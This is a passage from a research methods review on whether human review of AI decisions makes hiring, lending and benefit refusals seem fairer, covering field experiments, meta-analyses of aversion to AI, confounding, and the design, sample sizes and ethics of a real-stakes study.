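The likely explanation is that women expected less bias from an AI. In a separate survey of technology workers, women were 12 points more likely to expect bias against themselves from a hiring team than from an AI. Their concern had some basis, because professionals in the industry who later scored the applications gave women about three points less than men on a 100-point scale when they could see the applicants' names. When they also saw the AI's scores, the difference was about one point and no longer significant.

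This behaviour by real applicants counts against the idea that people generally prefer a human evaluator. It also fits Miller and Keiser's finding that black participants preferred traffic cameras to a mostly white police force. People who expect a human reviewer to be prejudiced may not be much reassured to learn that one will look at their case.

It is less clear how far the finding generalises. The estimate for women has a wide confidence interval, from about 2 to 34 points, because few women were in the AI group. In the larger Monash experiment, Avery and colleagues found that women were five points less likely than men to complete recorded interviews, but they saw no difference in this gap between versions of the interviews, including those evaluated by AI and by humans. The first experiment ended in early 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and asked for written answers instead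 of recordings. Either difference could explain why the pattern did not recur.

### Applicants who change how they present themselves

Real applicants can also react to an AI by changing how they present themselves, without dropping out or complaining. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) argue in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that people emphasise their analytical side when an AI assesses them because they believe that an AI values it more than intuition.

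The researchers posted two advertisements for an event planner on Upwork, a freelancing website. The advertisements were identical except that one said an AI would assess applications and the other said a person would. Applicants had to rate themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 278 applicants averaged 4.41 when they expected an AI and 4.02 when they expected a person, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.49). The researchers acknowledge that they could not guarantee random assignment on the platform.

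They also ran experiments in which people imagined applying to a college or for a job. The corresponding effect was 0.44 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.30 in one with a representative American sample. The field estimate is in the same direction and somewhat smaller, but it is too imprecise to show that the imagined applications exaggerated the effect.

A survey covered 1,421 real applicants who had played assessment games for an employment software company. The company had not told them whether a person or an algorithm judged them, and they suspected it was more an algorithm than a human, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm). Researchers can state in a vignette that a person made the decision, but real applicants may not believe the same statement, which would make the difference between a human and an algorithm smaller in practice. Applicants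 who suspected an algorithm more strongly also said they had adjusted their behaviour more, but the correlation was weak (0.12).

One of the later experiments, reported in *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (Petrova, 2026), varied human oversight. When participants read that an AI would screen applications first and a human manager would make the final decision, they still exaggerated their analytical traits, but less than when an AI was the only assessor. This was not a field experiment, and it measured self-presentation instead of perceived fairness. Still, it suggests that giving a human the final decision can bring people's behaviour closer to how they act towards a human assessor, though not all the way.

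The field experiments themselves leave a gap on oversight:

| Study | What differed between groups | Who evaluated, according to applicants | Behaviour observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | Human interviewer, AI interviewer or a choice | Always a human | Choice of interviewer, refusals, accepted offers |
| Avery and colleagues, 2026 | Interview format and evaluator | AI or hiring team (recorded interviews) | Completing the next step |
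| Avery and colleagues, 2024 | Evaluator | AI or hiring team | Completing the interview |
| Goergen and colleagues, Upwork | Evaluator | AI or human | Self-description |

None of these studies compares an AI that decides alone with one whose decisions a person checks. They provide good evidence on whether applicants tolerate AI in hiring, but no direct evidence on claim (b), that adding a person helps.

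### People who ask for a human review

None of these experiments tested review after a rejection either. Evidence on that has to come from people who can request a review, such as users whose posts a platform has removed, drivers whose accounts a platform has suspended, benefit claimants and people refused loans. Organisations' figures on these requests are easy to misread.

Take-up, the share of people who ask for a review, is a poor measure of how much they value it. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal after the kind of rejection described earlier. People who do not appeal may accept the decision, but they may also not know that they can appeal, expect to lose or think the sum too small to be worth the trouble. In the Philippines, 22% of applicants with a choice asked for a human interviewer, when doing so took almost no effort and nobody had rejected them yet. These are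 different requests from different people, so the gap does not show how much the effort of appealing matters. But a take-up figure reflects the terms on which an organisation offers human involvement as well as the demand for it.

Satisfaction among people who received a review is even harder to interpret, because it depends on how many of them won. Suppose the bank in the loan example refuses 1,000 applicants and 50 of them request a review. An officer approves 20 of these loans. If the winners rate the review 6 out of 7 and the losers 2.5, the average is:

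(20 × 6 + 30 × 2.5) / 50 = 3.9.

Now suppose the bank introduces a long form, so that only 25 people with strong cases still apply for a review, and 16 of them win. The average rises to:

(16 × 6 + 9 × 2.5) / 25 = 4.7.

Satisfaction has gone up, although neither the winners nor the losers think better of the review and four fewer people got their loan. The bank would learn more by reporting the winners' and losers' ratings separately, along with the number of people who never asked for a review. Even then, the losers' rating alone would not show whether they would have been angrier without a review.

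People who ask for a human also differ from those who do not. Applicants in the Philippines who chose a human had higher test scores than those who chose the AI. If people with stronger cases are also more likely to request a review of a refused loan, a high success rate among them is weak evidence of how many mistakes officers would find in the other refusals. Comparing the satisfaction of people who did and did not request a review would have the same problem.

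Administrative records avoid the low response rates of surveys. They can show how a system treated people, but usually not whether those people noticed the treatment or considered it fair. For example, the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a partly automated public employment service, covering about 497,000 records that matched candidates with vacancies. The audit found that similar overall results for different groups hid disparities by salary and age.

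### What case studies of workplaces leave out

Dong and colleagues pointed out that the weaknesses of case studies could explain why workers in those studies react more favourably to algorithms than vignette participants do.

Self-selection is probably the most serious problem. Suppose a company of 200 people introduces software that assigns their tasks, and half of them dislike it. Within a year, 50 of the 100 who dislike it leave, as do 10 of the other 100. A survey then finds that 90 of the remaining 140 workers, or 64%, are content with the software, up from 50%, even though nobody has changed their mind. New recruits could raise the figure further if people who dislike such software avoid applying.

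The web developer experiment may contain a real example. In the general survey of technology workers, women expected more bias from a human evaluator than from an AI. But women who completed the application were about equally likely to report concerns about bias whether their evaluator was a human or an AI. Avery and colleagues take this as a sign that the women who worried most about human bias had already dropped out. The groups were small and the two surveys reached different people, so the evidence is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, a researcher who interviewed only the people who stayed would have missed the concern that led others to drop out.

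Workers may also hide their views if they fear for their jobs, especially when their manager has arranged the interviews. This fear weakens the conclusions of a case study without a comparison group more than those of an experiment, because such a case study can report only the level of satisfaction.

A comparison group also helps rule out other explanations. If workers seem happier a year after a company introduces an algorithm with human review, the cause could be the review, the algorithm, a pay rise or a new manager. A comparison with a branch that has no review helps only if the branches were similar beforehand, and managers may well introduce review where workers have complained most. Review could then appear to make workers less satisfied even if it helped.

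Because of these weaknesses, case studies are a poor way to estimate how much human oversight improves perceived fairness. But they can show what an experiment should include, such as the Polish caseworkers' influence on the answers that the software processed.

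## Reading the meta-analyses that compare study methods

A single field experiment cannot show whether realistic studies generally find weaker reactions to AI than vignettes do. A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, can at least compare the two kinds of study. Three meta-analyses from 2025 do this, each covering more than a hundred studies. They concern claim (a), that people prefer a human decision to an automated one, so their evidence on oversight is only indirect.

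### How the comparison works

For each result, the researchers calculate Cohen's d, the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation. A negative d means people responded less favourably to the AI. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, for example, the gap between an official and an algorithm is a d of −0.16.

The researchers then regress these effect sizes on features of the studies:

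d = b₀ + b₁F + remaining variation

If F is 1 for field studies and 0 for all others, b₀ is the average effect in the other studies and b₁ is the difference between the two groups. A positive b₁ would mean less aversion to AI in field studies. More precise results usually get more weight, and the calculation accounts for the fact that results from the same article tend to be similar. Researchers can also add other study features to the equation, so that b₁ compares studies that share those features.

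### Realistic studies and aversion to AI

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 172 studies with 76,142 participants. The average effect was −0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14), so people were somewhat averse to AI.

The effects vary widely around the average. The prediction interval, the range where the true effect in a comparable new study would probably lie, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour AI. Aversion was stronger in law and public safety (−0.45) and social welfare (−0.40) than in operations and management (−0.12). But only 43 of the 440 effects came from the first two areas, so the overall average is weak evidence about cases involving benefit claimants or defendants.

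According to the abstract of *Not all AI is created equal*, effects shrink as studies become more ecologically valid. This would suggest that vignettes exaggerate people's aversion. The detailed results that the researchers published online, under the title *Descriptive Statistics*, support this much less clearly:

| Feature of the study | Average d with it | Average d without it | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Effects with it |
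|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field setting | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.04 (−0.32 to 0.24) | 21 |
| Incentives | −0.16 | −0.22 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.29) | 52 |
| Behaviour as the outcome | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.25) | 67 |
| More than text, such as images | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.06 (−0.36 to 0.24) | 43 |
| Each participant saw both AI and human | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | 47 |

The first four features make a study more realistic. Aversion is slightly lower in studies with incentives or behavioural outcomes and slightly higher in studies with field settings or richer materials, but none of the four differences is statistically significant. A test that combined several features into one measure of realism could detect a trend that tests of single features miss, but it would not show which feature was responsible.

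These results also do not rule out an effect of realism. Only 21 effects come from field settings, so the interval includes both no aversion in the field and more than twice as much as elsewhere.

The only significant difference in the table is that people who saw both an AI and a human were more averse to the AI than people who saw only one of them. In the £16 experiment, every participant saw all four arrangements, so the drop in applications under ChatGPT might have been smaller if each person had seen only one.

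### Attitudes and behaviour

The other two meta-analyses give less reason to think that attitude measures exaggerate people's aversion to AI. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than a human and the decision didn't call for a personal approach (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred a human (d = −0.50).

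Coders, not participants, supplied these ratings. This is a weakness for research on decision subjects because a recruiter may consider CV screening impersonal while an applicant considers it very personal, as MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* points out.

Preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. It was also stronger when participants saw only one option, which fits the last row of the table above. The result for behaviour suggests that people who speak well of AI are less keen to use it than they sound. It does not settle whether people who speak badly of AI avoid it less than they say they would, which matters more for a vignette about a refused loan.

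Qin and colleagues also checked whether weak studies had produced their main result. They scored each study on whether it reported a power analysis, preregistration, the exclusion of participants and an attention check. After they dropped the studies that scored below the median, people still preferred AI under the favourable conditions (d = 0.23) and a human otherwise (−0.39 to −0.67). But this score measures how carefully researchers worked and reported, so a study that uses a vignette about an imaginary loan can still score well. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists tests for crowdsourced samples and publication year, but none for real stakes or field settings.

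Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, provide a third check, based on 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. The average effect size was −0.15. Aversion was similar in attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17), and the two were not significantly different (p = 0.74).

The picture changed when they put 22 features into one regression:

| Feature | Change in d, other features held constant | 95% confidence interval |
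|---|---|---|
| Behaviour instead of attitudes | −0.27 | −0.41 to −0.13 |
| Incentives | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.56 |
| Real-world setting | −0.04 | −0.41 to 0.34 |
| Each additional year | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

Behaviour now showed clearly more aversion than attitudes. Incentives may have hidden part of this difference. If all 72 effects from incentivised studies were among the 160 behavioural ones, incentives would raise the behavioural average by (72 / 160) × 0.36 = 0.16. That would offset more than half of the −0.27 difference, and other features would have to account for the rest. The estimate for real-world settings is almost uninformative because it depends on only seven effects.

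The direction of the difference between attitudes and behaviour therefore varies with the dataset and the other features in the regression. The definition of behaviour may contribute to this. Li and colleagues include intentions to use AI in their definition of behavioural acceptance. Zehnle and colleagues classified 131 effects as behavioural responses, with an average of −0.22, but only 67 as having a behavioural outcome, with an average of −0.14. The larger group presumably also includes intentions. When a paper reports that "behaviour" shows more or less aversion than attitudes, readers should check whether the participants acted or only stated an intention.

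### Why these comparisons are not causal

Researchers choose whether to use real stakes, and studies that use them also tend to differ in other ways from studies that don't, so comparing the two groups may not isolate the effect of stakes. Fitzgerald raises this objection to a meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), which found no significant difference in anchoring effects between studies with and without real stakes. Economists usually pay participants according to their choices, while psychologists often do not, and the two disciplines also differ in their procedures and participants. If every incentivised experiment used economics students and every hypothetical one used psychology students, a difference in results could be due to the students rather than the stakes.

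The size of the error depends on the same kind of product as the error from an unrepresentative sample:

apparent effect of incentives = true effect + (difference in how common the other feature is) × (effect of the other feature)

The true effect here is β₃ in Fitzgerald's equation.

The second term could be large, for example because studies differ in the human they compare the AI with. In the data from Zehnle and colleagues, average aversion was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not. Experiments with real money often use another participant as the human, as the £16 experiment and *Ruled by robots* did. If the human were a non-expert in 60% of incentivised studies but only 10% of hypothetical ones, the incentivised studies would show less aversion by (0.60 − 0.10) × (0.01 + 0.27) = 0.14, even if money had no effect. That is twice the difference of 0.07 that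 Zehnle and colleagues found.

Publication year could have a similar effect. Average aversion in their data fell from −0.42 in 2015–2019 to −0.12 from 2020 onwards. If 90% of incentivised studies but only 60% of the others came from the later period, year alone would produce a difference of 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 between the two groups. The published analyses test each feature separately, so they cannot rule this out.

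Confounding can also hide a real effect. For instance, if researchers mostly used real stakes to study the kinds of decision that people least want to leave to AI, the incentivised studies would find more aversion for that reason, which could mask a reduction caused by the stakes.

Li and colleagues partly address the problem by controlling for year, region, student samples and other features. But their regression omits the human's expertise and estimates 22 coefficients from only 61 publications. It can also adjust only for features that researchers recorded, so it cannot replace random assignment.

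The incentives may also be the wrong kind. Li and colleagues describe them as rewards for better performance or accuracy. A participant who earns more for an accurate forecast has a good reason to use an accurate algorithm, but a loan applicant does not choose whether to use the bank's program and may lose money because of it.

Abel and colleagues varied performance pay at random and found that it hardly changed the gap in rated fairness between AI and human evaluation. The upper end of the confidence interval for that change is about 0.26 standard deviations, below the 0.36 that Li and colleagues found across studies. The experiment does not refute Li and colleagues' estimate, because the outcomes and tasks differ, but it is a reason not to apply that estimate to fairness ratings.

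### Aversion over time

The decline in aversion is better supported than any effect of realism, because both Zehnle and colleagues and Li and colleagues found it. Its size is less certain. Li and colleagues estimate a change of 0.02 a year, or 0.10 over five years, with other features held constant. In Zehnle and colleagues' dataset, the average rose by 0.30 from one period to the next. Part of that rise may come from changes in the tasks and systems studied, but differences between the datasets could also explain the gap.

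The decline also depends on the kind of response. Zehnle and colleagues found no aversion from 2020 onwards in cognitive responses, such as judgements of competence (0.02), but some in feelings (−0.17) and behavioural responses (−0.19). A fairness rating involves both judgement and feeling, so it is unclear which figure applies to it.

Their data end in 2023, and the latest articles Qin and colleagues included are from 2022. Most of the results therefore predate widespread chatbot use and most of the experiments with pay and real applicants described above. The three meta-analyses also draw on overlapping research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent sets of studies would be.

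### Autonomy as a substitute for oversight

None of the three meta-analyses tested human oversight directly. The closest feature is the AI's autonomy. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, a highly significant difference of 0.23. Li and colleagues also found more aversion to AI that acts with little or no human intervention than to AI that only gives advice. The difference was 0.17 when they tested this feature alone and 0.34 when they held the other features constant.

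It is tempting to read these figures as oversight effects. They lie close to the range that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found for low and high human involvement (0.13 and 0.36). But each figure compares two gaps from different studies. If L is the response to AI with limited autonomy, E the response to AI with extensive autonomy, and H₁ and H₂ the responses to the humans in the two sets of studies, then:

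(L − H₁) − (E − H₂) = (L − E) + (H₂ − H₁)

The difference equals the advantage of limited autonomy, L − E, only if people respond equally well to the humans in both sets of studies. If studies of highly autonomous AI more often compare it with experts, H₂ is probably higher than H₁, so the difference probably overstates the advantage.

Limited autonomy also often differs from oversight. A patient can ignore an AI's treatment advice, but when an AI advises a loan officer, only the officer can ignore it, and the applicant has no more control than if the AI decided alone. People may prefer advisory AI because they want to decide for themselves, and review by a bank employee does not satisfy that wish.

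Li and colleagues also tested a feature called human involvement, which they defined as the user's own participation in or oversight of the AI's work. It made no clear difference (0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.23). Because the feature concerns involvement by the user, this result is not evidence against review by an official.

### Less aversion need not mean a smaller oversight effect

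Suppose that realistic studies did show less aversion to AI. It would not follow that vignettes exaggerate the benefit of human review, because the two quantities involve different comparisons:

oversight effect = (supervised AI − human alone) − (AI alone − human alone)

The meta-analyses mainly estimate the second bracket. Li and colleagues, for example, included only studies that compared AI with humans. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 effects, more than twice as many as any of the other three, but it also compared automated agents with human ones.

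If the second bracket moves from −0.21 to zero, the oversight effect shrinks by 0.21 only if the first bracket stays the same, and it may not. People who come to trust algorithms more may also think better of an official who uses one, which would leave the oversight effect unchanged. Or they may decide that the official adds nothing, which would shrink it. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's policing scenario, oversight raised the ratings even though participants did not prefer the officer to the algorithm.

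A meta-analysis can estimate how study method changes the oversight effect only if it includes many experiments that test both AI alone and supervised AI. The five vignette experiments compared earlier and the £16 experiment are too few for a regression, and only one of the six made participants' pay depend on the decision.

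## Designing a study of human review under real conditions

To find out how decision subjects react to human review, researchers need experiments that run the same algorithm with and without a reviewer and in which the decisions have real consequences. Only the £16 experiment comes close, and it measured whether people applied, not whether they considered the procedure fair. Designing a better test involves six choices, and the number of participants needed constrains most of them.

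### Choosing a claim and a matching outcome

A bank that asks whether review makes refusals seem fairer is asking about claim (b), so its comparison group is the algorithm alone. The outcome also has to fit the question:

| Question about review | Outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does it make decisions seem fairer? | Rating | Costs nothing to give |
| Do people want it? | Choice of procedure | People may pick whoever is likely to favour them |
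| Does it change how hard people work? | Effort | Depends on how much they care about the task |
| Does it change the number of complaints? | Appeals | Few people appeal |
| Does it stop people from leaving? | Exit, such as not applying | People need somewhere else to go |

A fairness rating is usually the best main outcome for this bank, because fairness is a judgement and every participant can make one. Rare behaviour, such as appealing, requires very large samples. If 5% of refused applicants appeal, the rate Cigna expected among its patients, detecting a drop to 4% requires about 6,700 refused applicants in each group. The drop would also be hard to interpret, because human review might satisfy applicants or convince them that an appeal is hopeless.

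### Using a real algorithm and a real reviewer

Alekseev and Strobel (2026), in *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, distinguish four types of experiment:

- Conceptual. The AI is only a label, as in most vignettes.
- Stylised. Researchers build a working algorithm just for the study, such as a formula that predicts performance.
- Quasi-natural. An AI that someone developed for other purposes works in a controlled setting, for example when ChatGPT scores applications for a prize.
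- Natural. Such an AI does its normal job, for instance screening a bank's real customers.

The taxonomy does not rank any type of experiment as best. Natural experiments produce results that an organisation can apply directly, but they are hard to arrange and repeat. Stylised experiments give researchers the most control over the algorithm's errors. A quasi-natural experiment is a sensible first test of human review because it uses a realistic AI and does not need a bank's cooperation. But the taxonomy classifies only the AI, so a researcher could still combine a real language model with an invented reviewer.

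Irlenbusch and colleagues used real human and AI evaluators. They recruited 600 people online as employers and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o model nearly the same instructions. Each employer was paid £1 to score four applications, plus 40 pence for every sum that their top-ranked candidate had solved, which gave them a reason to judge carefully. Applicants received their money only after the employers had finished, so the two groups did not have to be online at the same time.

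A study of review should also state how long reviewers take, what they see and whether they can overturn a refusal. Instructions alone do not guarantee careful review. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Dolan (2026) describes a study in which experts accepted wrongly harsh decisions more often when they believed an AI had made them. The researcher should therefore run the review on a trial batch, record the times and reversals, and give participants the measured figures. With 200 refusals and a true reversal rate of 10%, the estimated rate would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

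### Invented algorithms and invented reviewers

Many researchers fake the AI instead of using a real one. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a hidden assistant played prerecorded messages in a robotic voice while participants believed that an autonomous system was answering. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) describes a study of meal choices in which researchers simulated an AI so they could control its errors. Other researchers use a real model but misdescribe it. In another of Collins's examples, researchers told participants that a model was 85% accurate, but only 58% of the predictions participants saw in the main task were correct.

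Participants may not believe the story. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), no participant suspected a sham AI, even when interviewers asked about deception. But people may find it easier to believe in software than in a stranger who will spend five minutes on their application for a small bonus.

The other risk is to later studies, because crowdworkers who learn that one reviewer did not exist may doubt that the next one does. Evidence on this is mixed. *What is considered deception in experimental economics?* (Charness, Samek and van de Ven, 2021) cites two similar experiments. In one, deceived participants differed from others in whether they returned and in some of their later choices. In the other, deception changed people's beliefs about researchers but not their behaviour. If the doubts carry over, studies that use real reviewers will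 underestimate the effect of human review.

Withholding information is less serious than giving false information. Researchers broadly agree that false statements are deception and that not disclosing the hypothesis isn't, but they disagree about many of the cases in between. Charness and colleagues surveyed 788 researchers, and about half considered each of several borderline practices mostly appropriate if there was no other good way to answer the research question.

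Cooper (2014) gives four conditions under which deception might be acceptable. It must cause no unusual harm, the study must be prohibitively difficult without it, participants must learn the truth afterwards, and the results must be valuable enough to justify the deception. Inventing a reviewer fails the second condition because using a real one is feasible. Checking 400 refusals for five minutes each takes about 33 hours, which most research budgets can cover. Collins similarly points out that language models have made it much easier to provide a working AI, although researchers then have less control over its mistakes.

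Studies that cannot avoid deception can copy the procedure in *Who are you?* (2026), in which the researchers concealed that one player in a game was an AI. They obtained separate ethics approval, asked participants about their suspicions before revealing the truth, and then followed a script to explain what had happened.

### Crossing the kind of review with the stakes

Suppose participants write a short application for a £10 bonus and a language model accepts or refuses it. The researcher randomly assigns each of them to one of three procedures:

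| Review | What participants read |
|---|---|
| None | The program decides. No person looks at your application before you receive the result. |
| Nominal | If the program refuses your application, a reviewer looks at its score for about ten seconds and can overturn the refusal. |
| Substantive | If the program refuses your application, a reviewer reads all of it for about five minutes and can overturn the refusal. |

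The nominal and substantive reviewers have the same power but differ in how closely they look. To test the effect of that power, the researcher would need another group whose reviewer reads everything but can only comment.

Half of the participants in each group can win the £10, while the other half only imagine that they can. Both halves should write an application. If the second half only read about the procedure, as in an ordinary vignette, the two halves would differ in effort as well as in whether they could win money.

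Crossing review with stakes makes it possible to estimate β₃, the hypothetical bias in effects. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts an old dispute about factorial designs. The statistician Frank Yates argued that only these designs could measure an interaction, while Jerzy Neyman considered interactions "practically undetectable". The sample sizes below show that both were partly right.

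A study can limit the cost of real stakes by paying only a random selection of participants. Fitzgerald recommends that economists accept this design, provided that everyone knows about it in advance. If 2,352 people competed for a £10 bonus and half succeeded, the bonuses would cost about £11,800. Paying one winner in ten would cut that to about £1,200. But nobody knows whether a one-in-ten chance of £10 produces the same oversight effect as a certain £10, because most studies of such payments have varied only the stakes.

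The bonus also has to depend on the decision. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with an AI's help. Of the 88 papers that described the components of pay, 41 mentioned only a fixed fee. A fixed fee pays people for their time, but they lose nothing when the program refuses them.

### How many people the study needs

For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect has to be 2.8 times its standard error. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, uses this rule to show why interactions are so demanding. With effects in standard deviations and groups of equal size, the total numbers are:

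people for a two-group comparison = (2 × 2.8 / effect)²

people for an interaction in a two-by-two design = (4 × 2.8 / interaction)²

An oversight effect of 0.4 therefore takes (5.6 / 0.4)² = 196 people. If real stakes halve that effect, the interaction is 0.2, and detecting it takes (11.2 / 0.2)² = 3,136 people, 16 times as many. The number depends heavily on how much the effect changes:

| Effect when imagined | Effect when real | Interaction | People needed |
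|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 196 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 784 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 1,600 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3,136 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 12,544 |

With 784 people in each of its six groups, the full design needs 4,704 people. That is enough to test whether stakes change the effect of substantive review, but not whether they change the effect of nominal review. If nominal review has an effect of 0.13, as low involvement did in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, a study would need about 30,000 people across four groups to detect that real stakes halve the effect.

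A bank that only wants to know whether review helps when the decision is real does not need to test the interaction, so it can drop the groups that imagine the decision. Detecting an effect of 0.2 in real decisions takes 784 people across two groups, a quarter of the number needed to show that the effect is twice as large in a vignette.

With only 196 people, the two-by-two design would have a 10% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2, and the significant estimates would average about 0.7. Journals that prefer significant results would then publish mainly exaggerated estimates.

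Studies that measure yes-or-no choices need even more people. In the £16 experiment, giving a human the final say raised applications by 2.4 percentage points. At application rates near 32%, detecting a difference of that size between separate groups takes about 5,900 people per group. Detecting that real stakes halve the effect would take about 190,000 people in total, so testing this interaction is only practical with ratings.

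If every participant faced both procedures, the study would need about 2,000 people instead of the 11,800 needed for two separate groups, judging by the precision that Irlenbusch and colleagues achieved. But participants could then see what the researcher is comparing. Randomising the order and analysing first choices separately provides only a weak check on this, because with 1,191 people and four procedures, a difference in first choices would have a standard error of almost four percentage points.

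A cheaper way to reduce the sample size is to ask participants about their attitudes to automated decisions a few days before the experiment. If their answers correlate at 0.5 with their later fairness ratings, adjusting for the answers cuts the required sample by a quarter.

### Measuring before and after the result

Participants should rate the procedure after reading about it and again after learning the result. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), people whom an AI manager had selected as the best player considered the manager fairer than did those it had passed over. The reported statistics imply a gap of about 0.44 standard deviations, larger than the 0.36 for high human involvement. Without the first rating, the researcher could not tell how much of a participant's reaction concerns the procedure rather than the result.

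Real review creates a further problem because it changes some people's outcomes. Suppose the program refuses 100 people in each group, 20 of them wrongly, and substantive review corrects all 20 mistakes. People rightly refused rate the procedure 3 out of 7 with or without review. Those wrongly refused rate it 2 if the refusal stands and 6 if a reviewer overturns it.

| Comparison | No review | Substantive review | Difference |
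|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the program refused | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Everyone who received a final refusal | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| People whom a reviewer would refuse too | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The 0.8 is a real benefit, but it comes entirely from corrected mistakes. The 0.2 is an artefact that arises because review has removed the most aggrieved people from one group but not the other. To make the fair comparison in the last row, the researcher has to know which refusals a reviewer would have overturned in the group without review. Reviewers can therefore check every refusal in both groups, much as the evaluators in the £16 experiment scored every application, but their verdicts for the group without review should take effect only after its members have answered.

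Asking twice may also encourage people to repeat their first answer. The researcher can test for this by asking a random subset of the sample only the later question.

### Recruiting participants and checking for chatbots

Few researchers could recruit 4,704 people whom a bank has recently refused. A practical compromise is to run the full design with crowdworkers, then repeat the most important comparison, between no review and substantive review when the stakes are real, among people who face such decisions. Job centres and debt advice services could help to reach them. A sample of 196 would detect an effect of 0.4 but would probably miss one of 0.2, so a null result would not rule out a small effect.

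Chatbot use by participants matters more here than in an ordinary vignette study, because they write the text that the program judges. Almog and colleagues found signs that people paste in more text when they expect an AI to judge it. If the researcher removes suspected chatbot users after assigning participants to groups, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. It is safer to record typing and pasting in a short writing task before assignment and to exclude people on that basis. The researcher should still report suspicious behaviour during the experiment separately for each group.

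### Preregistering the interaction

With three procedures, two kinds of stakes and several outcomes, something will probably look significant by chance. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, suspects that many published interactions come from researchers who tried several analyses until one worked. To prevent this, the researcher should publish a plan before collecting data that names the main outcome, the exclusions, the sample size and one main comparison:

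β₃ = (substantive − none, when imagined) − (substantive − none, when real)

The plan should directly test the difference between the imagined and real effects. Data Colada warns against the common shortcut of concluding that two effects differ because only one is significant. With 98 people per group, an imagined effect of 0.40 and a real effect of 0.20 would each have a standard error of 0.14, so only the imagined effect would be significant. But the difference of 0.20 would have a standard error of 0.20, so chance could easily produce it.

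Even careful researchers add comparisons after registering their hypotheses. Irlenbusch and colleagues registered hypotheses about the four procedures and about revealing applicants' gender, but none about competitiveness, although one of their main conclusions depends on it. Findings from unregistered comparisons are worth reporting as ideas to test in the next study.

Showing that vignettes are accurate would take even more people. If researchers treat a difference of up to 0.1 standard deviations between the imagined and real effects as too small to matter, they would need about 13,700 people, even if the two effects are identical.

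### What a cheap vignette study can still do

At these prices, vignettes are a sensible way to decide what deserves a real test. A researcher with eight descriptions of human review could show each to 200 people for a few thousand pounds. That would show which descriptions people misunderstand and what they assume about the reviewer. It would also give a rough ranking, since a bias that shifts every rating equally leaves the order unchanged. The ranking would separate good options from bad ones but not options with similar ratings, because a difference between two options must be about 0.28 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected.

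Vignettes are also well suited to testing notices that people will only read. A bank choosing between two refusal letters can show both to customers and ask what they think happened to the application, to find out whether a sentence about the reviewer is clear or misleading.

### The ethics of withholding review

In a paid experiment, participants who go without review lose at most £10, and the researcher can correct this afterwards. Once participants have answered the last question, the researcher can apply the reviewers' verdicts to everyone and pay those whom the program wrongly refused. The wording in the table above remains true, because it states only that no person looks at the application before the result arrives.

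The harm is larger among a bank's real customers. If reviewers overturn 4 refusals in 100, a group of 1,000 refused applicants without review includes 40 people who would otherwise have got their loan. A researcher who expects reviewers to correct mistakes already knows that this group will lose something, so uncertainty about whether review makes people feel more fairly treated is not a good defence for withholding it.

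The law may rule out such a group anyway, because the GDPR gives many applicants a right to human intervention. The AI Act's oversight requirement, once it applies, will also cover fields such as hiring, law enforcement and health care, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains.

Researchers can often learn what they need without taking review away from anyone:

- Added review. Everyone keeps the right to ask for a person, and a random half also receive a review automatically. The comparison measures what automatic review adds, not what any review is worth.
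- Staggered introduction. An agency that can train reviewers in only a few offices at a time draws lots for the order. Until the last office has joined, the waiting offices serve as the comparison group. A lottery is a fair way to share out something scarce, but people in the same office resemble each other. With 100 people in each of 20 offices and a modest correlation of 0.05 within offices, 2,000 people provide about as much information as 340 independent ones.
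- Randomised notices. Every case receives the same review, but only half of the letters describe it. Both letters must be true and contain everything the law requires. The bank learns how people react to knowing about the review, and nobody loses the review itself.

Field researchers have found ways to compare procedures without deliberately giving anyone a worse decision. Jabarian and Henkel left the hiring decision to a recruiter in every group. Alekseev and Strobel describe an experiment at a Colombian bank in which committees of loan officers decided every case, and only their access to a computer-generated credit score varied. They also describe an experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, where either a supervisor or a computer gave workers lists of items to collect. The lists were drawn at random from the same pool, so neither group had harder work, yet workers considered the computer's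 assignments fairer and were about 18% more productive with them.

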